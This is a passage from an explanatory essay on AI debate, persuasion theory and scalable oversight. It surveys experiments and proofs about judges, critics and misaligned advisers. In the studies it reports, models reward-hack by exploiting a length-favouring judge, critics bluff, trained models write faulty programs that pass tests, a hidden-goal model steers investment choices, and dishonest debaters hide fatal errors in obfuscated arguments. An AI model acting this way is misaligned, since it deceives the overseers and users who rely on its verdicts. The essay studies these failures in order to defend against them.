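One way to help a judge is debate, in which a critic argues against an answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it on school-competition mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, while the critic's was the rest. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

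In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, and the verdicts remained reliable for much longer. When the reward came from the correct answers, accuracy reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

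The gain in peak accuracy is only about two percentage points. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge. But a limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

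The players' instructions mattered less than their rewards. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned the same nitpicking as one told to attack. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached a peak accuracy close to the usual level.

Pointing out a flaw also lost some of its advantage in this setup, because the judge ruled on the final answer, and one faulty step does not prove that answer wrong. A judge who sees such a step may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes verification much harder than finding a local error. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the model in training learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

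### Human judges who lack facts

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views on the disease and half had skeptical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, using reference sources. In another 448, a single copy acted as a consultant and argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a consultant went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

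When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4 to 56.0 percent with a consultant. A receiver who could compute the best choice and knew how the experimenters had assigned the consultant's side would not lose accuracy on average, so these judges gave some of the arguments too much weight.

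Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single consultant did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The debate group started about ten points lower, so the final difference between the groups is smaller than the debate group's gain. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

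Debate was less reliable with models as judges. With no beliefs imposed on the models, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the relevant facts already, so they had less to gain. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, model judges with humanlike personas were 78.5 percent accurate after debate, and people were 70.1 percent accurate.

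### A misaligned adviser and an easy choice

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model directly to an AI sender. The state is a string of n bits, which the AI sees. The human knows only the prior and wants to guess as many bits correctly as possible. The AI commits to a signaling scheme and wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible, whatever the bits are.

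Let R₀ be the expected number of bits the human guesses correctly using the prior alone. The human can't do worse than R₀ on average, because extra information can't hurt a receiver who computes the best choice exactly. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the AI uses a scheme that is optimal for itself, the human guesses at most 3/2 R₀ bits correctly on average. This bound limits how much a misaligned adviser's information can help, but doesn't guarantee that it helps at all.

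The proof starts from a conflict of interest. Let x be the true value of a bit and a the human's guess. If the guess is correct, count one point for the human, and if it is 1, count one point for the AI. The total is never more than 1 + x. Let R be the expected number of correct guesses, S the expected number of guesses of 1, and P the expected number of bits that are 1. Then

R + S ≤ n + P.

R must therefore be small when S is large. Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can always achieve a fairly large S, using a scheme in which it draws a second string at random from the prior and announces both strings without revealing which is true. If the strings differ, each is equally likely to be true. Any bit that is 1 in either string is then 1 with probability at least 1/2, so the human is willing to guess 1.

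If a bit is 1 with prior probability p, the human guesses 1 with probability 2p − p² under this scheme. No obedient scheme can achieve more than min{1, 2p}. Let M be the sum of these limits over all the bits. The scheme gives the AI at least (M + P)/2, so its optimal scheme does too, and R₀ equals n + P − M. It follows that

R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = (n + R₀)/2.

The human can guess at least half the bits correctly from the prior, so n is at most 2R₀, and the right-hand side is at most 3/2 of R₀.

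With a single bit, this is the apple seller's game, and the human gains nothing. The same is true for any number of independent bits, because the AI can use the apple seller's scheme on each one separately. If the bits are correlated, a message about one also changes beliefs about the others, and the AI may have to reveal useful information. In a six-bit example, the human expects 3.1 correct guesses from the prior and up to 3.9 under an optimal scheme for the AI. The ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26, so the best general limit is between 39/31 and 3/2.

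The human has 2ⁿ possible guesses but doesn't need to compare them. Utility is the number of correct bits, so the best response is to consider each bit separately and guess 1 if its posterior probability of being 1 is at least 1/2. Additive utility like this also makes choice tractable in Camara's theorem. Yachbes and Tardos leave utilities with interactions between bits for future work.

Neither limit applies to a receiver who can't find the best response. Such a receiver can do worse than with the prior alone, as the greedy knapsack buyer did. The receiver can also gain by much more than half, for example when a seller recommends an item worth many times the bundle that a plain greedy buyer would have packed.

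### Where the analogy fails

A trained model resembles a committed sender in that its weights fix the probability of each output for each prompt. But nobody announces these probabilities in a form a judge could use, and further training changes them.

Suppose 40 percent of a model's programs are correct, and a reviewer accepts every program that passes a few simple tests. Correct programs always pass. At first, 20 percent of faulty programs pass too, so a program that passes is correct with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.12), or 77 percent. After training on approval, 80 percent of faulty programs pass, and the probability falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.48), or 45 percent. The reviewer should now reject even the programs that pass, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the change will still accept them, and so accept 88 percent of all programs. A reviewer who knew the model's rule and responded optimally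 would accept at most 80 percent, whatever the rule.

A sender in a persuasion game also knows the state, while a model may be unable to tell whether its answer is correct, as was often the case in the disputed reading task. In the game, nature draws the state, but training changes both the quality of a model's outputs and their presentation.

Judges may fail because they lack facts, misjudge how reliable a cue is, or lack computing power. Most of the experiments can't separate these causes. The people who judged claims about COVID-19 didn't have the debaters' sources. Carro and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their task to its specialist content rather than to long chains of reasoning. Wen and colleagues' programming reviewers had the relevant facts but too little time, and training the model had also made passing tests a less reliable sign that a program was correct.

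Kenton and colleagues came closest to varying computing power alone. In a further experiment, they turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge was the same model, so its stored knowledge had not changed. Without a critic, the model in training learned to exploit this weaker judge faster than the normal one. A critique made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable, and a rebuttal from the solver helped further, though it did not help the normal judge. With both a critique and a rebuttal, accuracy under the weaker judge was nearly as high as under the normal judge with only a critique.

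This suggests that other players can do some of a judge's reasoning, although the critic facing the weaker judge often bluffed and made false claims about the solution. The experiment is an imperfect test of computing power, because a model that can't write out its reasoning may also fail to recall useful facts.

An experiment on code review could separate the causes by telling some reviewers how often the model's faulty programs pass simple tests and letting others run far more tests. In the example with 40 percent correct programs, training on approval reduces the share of correct verdicts from 88 to 52 percent. Reviewers who learned the new pass rate would reject everything and be right 60 percent of the time, and they could do better only by finding the bugs.

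## Ways to protect a receiver who cannot optimize

A code reviewer can judge better after learning how often faulty programs pass simple tests, but a knapsack buyer whose beliefs are correct needs help with the choice itself. That help can change the buyer's options, how the buyer searches them, what a seller must show before the buyer accepts, or who else gets to speak. Published work on persuasion covers acceptance rules, competing senders and AI debate. The arguments about menus, search procedures and optimality bounds apply standard optimization results to the knapsack examples and are not published results about persuasion.

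### Smaller menus and separate budgets

One protection is to limit the receiver to a menu small or simple enough to search completely. The receiver then picks the best option on the menu given what they know, so information again can't hurt on average within that menu. However, the receiver loses the value of the options left out. Take the earlier buyer who can carry either S, which weighs 6, or two rivals that weigh 5 each. With the repaired greedy rule, this buyer averaged 7.6 under the seller's best scheme. If the shop stocks nothing heavier than 5, the buyer takes both rivals and always gets 10, a gain of 2.4. But the buyer also misses S when it is good. If the seller would have disclosed everything, the buyer would have averaged 10.6 with S in stock, so the restriction loses 0.6.

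Standard sizes have a similar effect. If every item weighs the same, the feasible bundles form a matroid and the greedy rule finds the best one after any message. A buyer with forty goods could also sort them into eight groups of five and spend at most an eighth of the budget on each group. Each group has 32 possible bundles, so the buyer has 256 to check instead of more than a trillion. Good news about one item can then displace only items in its own group. The buyer gives up every bundle that spends more than an eighth of the budget on one group, including any with a single item that costs more than that.

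A short menu does not protect the buyer if the seller writes it. The seller who earns a commission on Y could offer just two packages, "X" and "Y and B1". The buyer would compare them correctly and take the second, worth 9, because the bundle worth 10 is not on the menu. Someone with no stake in the sale has to choose the packages, and that person faces the hard problem on behalf of every buyer.

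### Better, random and undisclosed procedures

A better approximation ratio limits the harm a message can do. The repaired greedy rule guarantees the buyer, on average, half the value of the best bundle under the prior, and the rounding method with a 1 percent error guarantees 99 percent of that value. Neither method stops a seller from getting a small item into a large basket.

Searching carefully only some of the time can be enough to protect a buyer. In the example with S, a careful buyer could run the greedy rule once from each starting item, which finds the two rivals together. Suppose the buyer does this on a random share of occasions, and the seller knows the share but not the occasions. A scheme that raises the probability that S is good to 1/2 now sells S only when the buyer is careless, while one that raises it to 5/6 sells S either way. If the buyer is careful 39 percent of the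 time, the first scheme still sells slightly more, and the buyer averages about 8.5. At 41 percent the seller switches to the second scheme, and the buyer averages 10. As with random tax audits, most of the benefit comes from the change in the seller's behavior, so the seller has to know about the careful searches.

Keeping the procedure secret can also help, as it did for the satisficer whose threshold the seller didn't know. This protection ends once the seller can run the buyer's software on test cases. Random search still protects the buyer after such testing, because the seller may know the whole program and still not know the next draw.

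### Proving that a bundle is nearly the best

Even when a buyer can't confirm that a recommended bundle is the best one, the buyer can often confirm quickly that it is close. Let W be the weight limit, and let item i weigh wᵢ and have expected value uᵢ. Pick any number λ ≥ 0 as an imaginary price per unit of weight. Then every bundle B within the limit satisfies

Σ_{i ∈ B} uᵢ = λ Σ_{i ∈ B} wᵢ + Σ_{i ∈ B} (uᵢ − λwᵢ) ≤ λW + Σᵢ max(0, uᵢ − λwᵢ).

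The inequality holds because the bundle weighs at most W and the last sum counts every item worth more than its imaginary price and ignores the others. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the value of every bundle, and computing it takes one pass through the items.

In the example with Y, the weight limit is 10. With λ = 1, only X is worth more than its imaginary price (6.6 compared with 6), so no bundle within the limit can be worth more than 10 + 0.6 = 10.6. "Y and B1" is worth 9, or 85 percent of this bound, and "B1 and B2" is worth 10, or 94 percent. A buyer who demands proof that a bundle is worth at least 90 percent of the best one accepts only the second.

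The seller can supply λ, and the buyer doesn't need to trust the choice, because every λ gives a true bound and a bad one only raises the bound and makes the seller's bundle look worse. By linear-programming duality, the lowest such bound equals the best value the buyer could get by taking fractions of items, which here means all of X and four fifths of B1. The best fractional bundle cuts at most one item, so the lowest bound exceeds the value of the best whole bundle by less than the value of a single item. Such proofs therefore work well for large baskets of small goods.

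They still leave the seller some room. If Y were worth 4.6, "Y and B1" would be worth 9.6 and would pass the 90 percent test. The test can also reject honest advice. Suppose there are only two goods, each with a weight of 6 and a value of 6. The best bundle is worth 6, but no λ gives a bound below 10, so even the best bundle fails the test.

Splitting the problem into cases gives tighter proofs. With X in the bag, nothing else fits and the total is 6.6. Without X, the bound at λ = 1 is exactly 10. From these two short calculations, the buyer knows that no bundle beats "B1 and B2". On harder problems, the number of cases can grow exponentially. Most computer scientists doubt that a short proof always exists, as they do for proofs that a program never fails.

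A foundation choosing among conflicting projects can ask for a different kind of proof. If someone sorts the forty projects into twelve groups so that any two projects in the same group conflict, the foundation can fund at most twelve, because it can fund only one from each group. This bound can also be loose. If five projects are arranged in a ring and each conflicts only with its two neighbors, the foundation can fund two, but any such sorting needs at least three groups.

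### Deciding in advance what evidence to accept

A receiver who only has to accept or reject can announce beforehand what evidence will be enough. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a sender who always wants acceptance and a receiver who wants to accept only in some states. In each state, the sender can show certain pieces of evidence and can't forge others. The receiver commits to a probability of accepting for each piece, and the sender then shows the available piece most likely to win acceptance.

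A made-up hiring example shows how the pieces interact. Of 100 applicants, 50 are suitable, of whom 30 have only a portfolio and 20 have only a certificate. Of the 50 unsuitable applicants, 5 have only a portfolio, 15 have only a certificate, 10 have both and 20 have neither.

| Evidence the employer accepts | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Certificates | 45 |
| Portfolios | 65 |
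| Either | 70 |

Accepting only certificates is worse than hiring nobody. But accepting both portfolios and certificates is better than accepting only portfolios, because ten of the unsuitable certificate holders would be hired on their portfolios anyway.

This example is easy to solve even on a large scale because each suitable applicant has just one piece of evidence, and Hoefer and colleagues credit Sher with a polynomial-time method for that case. In general, they prove that getting within a factor of 2 − ε of the best rule is NP-hard for any constant ε > 0. A receiver can get within a factor of 2 by ignoring the evidence and always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often, because that choice is right at least half the time. So in the worst case, no fast method for designing rules can guarantee appreciably better results than this.

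Better guarantees are possible in many special cases. If each state allows at most two pieces of evidence, Hoefer and colleagues get within a factor of 1.1 of the optimum. The best rule is also easy to find if every acceptable state has a piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any unsuitable sender who has it also has everything else a sender in that acceptable state could show. Glazer and Rubinstein had shown that the best rule in this model never needs to randomize, and that the receiver follows it in some equilibrium even without commitment. Random checks may be necessary in a related model where the receiver can verify only one of several facts about the sender.

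An acceptance rule suits a receiver with little computing power because all the hard work is done before the message arrives, and the receiver then only looks up the evidence in a list. Its weakness is that it assumes the sender can't forge anything. In Wen and colleagues' study, passing a few simple tests gave reviewers useful evidence that a program was correct, until the model learned during training to write faulty programs that passed them.

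### A second sender

A buyer who can't search for a better bundle can still recognize one. If the seller recommends "Y and B1", a rival who earns a commission on B2 can show the buyer "B1 and B2". The buyer adds up the values and sees that the rival's bundle is worth 10 and the seller's is worth 9. Because the buyer can value any single bundle, they can also reject a rival's bundle at once if it is not better.

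A rival only has to beat 9, so it may offer something barely better for the buyer that suits its own interests. If the sellers can keep answering each other, each new offer raises the buyer's value until no seller can find an improvement or wants to reveal one. If every seller earns more from Y than from the B items, they may all stay silent.

A rival's silence is weaker evidence than a counterexample. Suppose half of all recommendations are the best available, and a rival finds and shows a better bundle 80 percent of the time when one exists. If the rival stays silent, the probability that the recommendation is the best is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

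Most theory about several senders concerns information about the state instead of better actions. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, let senders who know the same state announce signaling schemes at the same time. The receiver sees all the messages and responds exactly. Even with only two senders, finding one sender's best scheme against the other's is NP-hard, and so is coming within a small additive error of it. The other sender's possible messages leave the receiver with different beliefs, so a sender has to plan for all of them with one scheme, much like someone addressing a crowd. (Collina and colleagues, whose own work on competition appears below, describe this as a result about the receiver's best response, but the theorem is about a sender's.)

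Finding an equilibrium among the senders is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game. The proof relies on the receiver having more than one best action in some state, and on particular ways of breaking ties. When the best action is unique in every state, full disclosure by all senders is an equilibrium, because no sender can change the receiver's belief alone. Hossain and colleagues show that the senders can also jointly convey the best action while each using fewer messages. In randomly generated games, however, a neural network typically found local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its scheme, that were better for every sender than full disclosure.

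Full disclosure by rival senders remains an equilibrium when the receiver follows a heuristic, because no single sender can control the receiver's belief, but it may not help the receiver. The plain greedy buyer who could carry either a light item S or a large item R got 10 with no message and 7.6 under full disclosure. If rivals disclosed only facts about S, this buyer would be worse off than with no message, so someone would also have to point out that R is the better buy.

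### Advisers with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several misaligned AI advisers can serve a user as well as an aligned one. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities is within ε of the user's, apart from a constant. For example, several drug companies might each sponsor a medical AI that is designed to help patients recover but favors the company's own drugs. These biases can cancel in the average even if no single AI is trustworthy.

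If an aligned adviser could teach the user the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium a user who responds exactly gets within 2ε of the utility that adviser would provide. If one of the misaligned advisers switched to the aligned adviser's policy, the user would do at least as well as with the aligned adviser, and would take the same actions whichever adviser had switched. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their utilities. That average is nearly the user's own utility, so the user must already be doing almost that well.

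This argument fails for a greedy user, because even perfect information may not lead such a user to the best bundle. Collina and colleagues have a second theorem for a user who makes random mistakes according to quantal response, but its bounds are of little use for bundles. The loss from these mistakes is at most log |A| / β, where |A| is the number of actions and β measures how closely the user approaches exact response. With 2⁴⁰ bundles, β has to be about 277 to bring this bound down to 0.1. The user must also learn the value of every bundle to within about 0.00009 to keep another error term below 0.1. The conversation that would teach these values is only guaranteed to finish within a number of rounds proportional to |A|, which here means trillions.

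Their third arrangement suits a limited receiver better because it requires no search through bundles. The user tries every adviser, then deals only with the one that gave the best average results. The theorem still assumes that the user can measure each adviser's expected value exactly.

The evidence for the condition on utilities is encouraging, but it comes from an artificial test. Collina and colleagues made 100 versions of an AI judge by rephrasing one prompt and had them assess 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of their assessments came much closer to those produced with the original prompt than any single version did.

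A second adviser can also help by warning the receiver without proposing anything. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as picking one of three investment funds while talking to an AI model. A model with a hidden goal succeeded in steering people's choices 65.4 percent of the time. This fell to 30.4 percent when a second, weaker model read the conversation and sent the person private warnings. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow honest advisers. In the investment task, the second model sometimes treated an honest broker's interest in expected returns as possible manipulation. Because the choices had few options, the experiment tests protection from a persuasive adviser but provides little evidence about problems where the best option is hard to find.

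### Debate as a search by opponents

Some claims can't be refuted with a single better bundle. Suppose an adviser claims that exactly 3 million of the 2⁴⁰ possible bundles are affordable and worth at least 9. An opponent can ask the adviser to split that total into two counts, one for bundles that include the first item and one for bundles that don't. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong count and asks the adviser to split it by the second item, and so on. After forty rounds a single bundle remains, and the buyer can check it in seconds.

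*AI safety via debate* (2018) generalizes this. It proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally for polynomially many steps. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including the best-bundle problem and the counting problem. The judge may not need to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for a question of length n, the judge only needs to look at a number of places in the transcript proportional to log n.

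The theorem requires little computation from the judge but a great deal from the debaters. In the counting debate, the opponent must know which of the two counts is wrong, and may have to go through half a trillion bundles to find out.

A dishonest debater can take advantage of this. Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and a debater claims that x is prime because it has no factor up to its square root. The debater divides that range into many intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can quickly test that x is not prime, but finding the false claim means factoring x. This is the obfuscated-argument problem. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of a research report, describes trials with human judges in which dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard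 to locate.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. The honest debater must be able to lay out the computation in steps that people can judge. A version people can judge can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own version is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out.

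In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the first debater still breaks the claim into parts, but the opponent gives each part a probability of being true instead of picking out the false one. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. When nobody can efficiently tell which part is false, the opponent can spread the doubt evenly across the parts, and the first debater has no efficient way to fault the estimates. The method works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the estimates are slightly off. The argument about factors is unstable, because a single false part among thousands overturns it.

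### Sensitive arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle the same class of arguments with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and a debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported as supporting it. An opponent who checks a random paper from the debater's two thirds therefore finds a false report with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could overturn it, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to error.

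The exact definition of sensitivity uses the same duality as the knapsack bound. Each part of the argument gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest sum of all the weights that satisfies this condition. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the conclusion is false and the opponent picks parts with probabilities proportional to the weights that achieve this minimum, each part picked is false with probability at least 1/ρ.

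The debate then continues with the chosen part, and after d levels the judge answers one small question. A false claim loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so 191 debates catch a false claim at least 95 percent of the time. With 99 parts at each level, checking everything would take nearly a million questions. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to predict what the other will do. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee is only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and it holds only on average over questions.

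Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and the judge can learn the answers to the small questions only by asking them. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^d. This limit matters for obedience, where the claim to check is that no other affordable bundle is better. That claim has one part for each alternative bundle, and a single false part overturns it, so with forty goods its sensitivity is about a trillion. Debating it bundle by bundle is infeasible unless the opponent has some other way to find a better bundle. The bound with the imaginary price λ avoids this limit because it is calculated from the items' weights and values, without checking bundles one at a time.

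### Judges who make mistakes

All these protocols need a judge who answers the last small question correctly. A greedy knapsack buyer can do this when the question is what one bundle is worth, because the buyer's heuristic affects only how they search for bundles. A judge who rewards length, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' early trials, fails this requirement.

Even rare errors matter when a protocol repeats the debate many times. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 percent of true final answers, and a single loss counted as proof of a lie, an honest debater would lose at least one of the 191 debates about 85 percent of the time. Consistent errors cause a different problem, because Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers to the small questions as the truth. If a heuristic always gets one kind of question wrong, honest debaters will lead the judge to whatever conclusion follows from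 those wrong answers.

The debaters also have to learn what persuades the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models a long series of questions on which two debaters see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. For every question, exactly one answer must be defensible against all possible replies. This condition also fails if a long enough speech can win the judge over to either answer.

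With such a judge, opposing debaters can still learn badly. In one example, debaters who each do as well as possible against the worst case give the wrong answer in up to half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that AI systems will ever solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, and think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from learned patterns. If so, an opponent may find a better bundle on familiar kinds of problems but miss it on unfamiliar ones.

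The last results concern a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make with a reliable judge. If k verdicts are wrong, there are cases in which any debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every question and k of those answers are wrong, the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong answers. Debaters who learn from a judge whose heuristic is wrong on 1 percent of questions may continue to make mistakes on far more than 1 percent of them.
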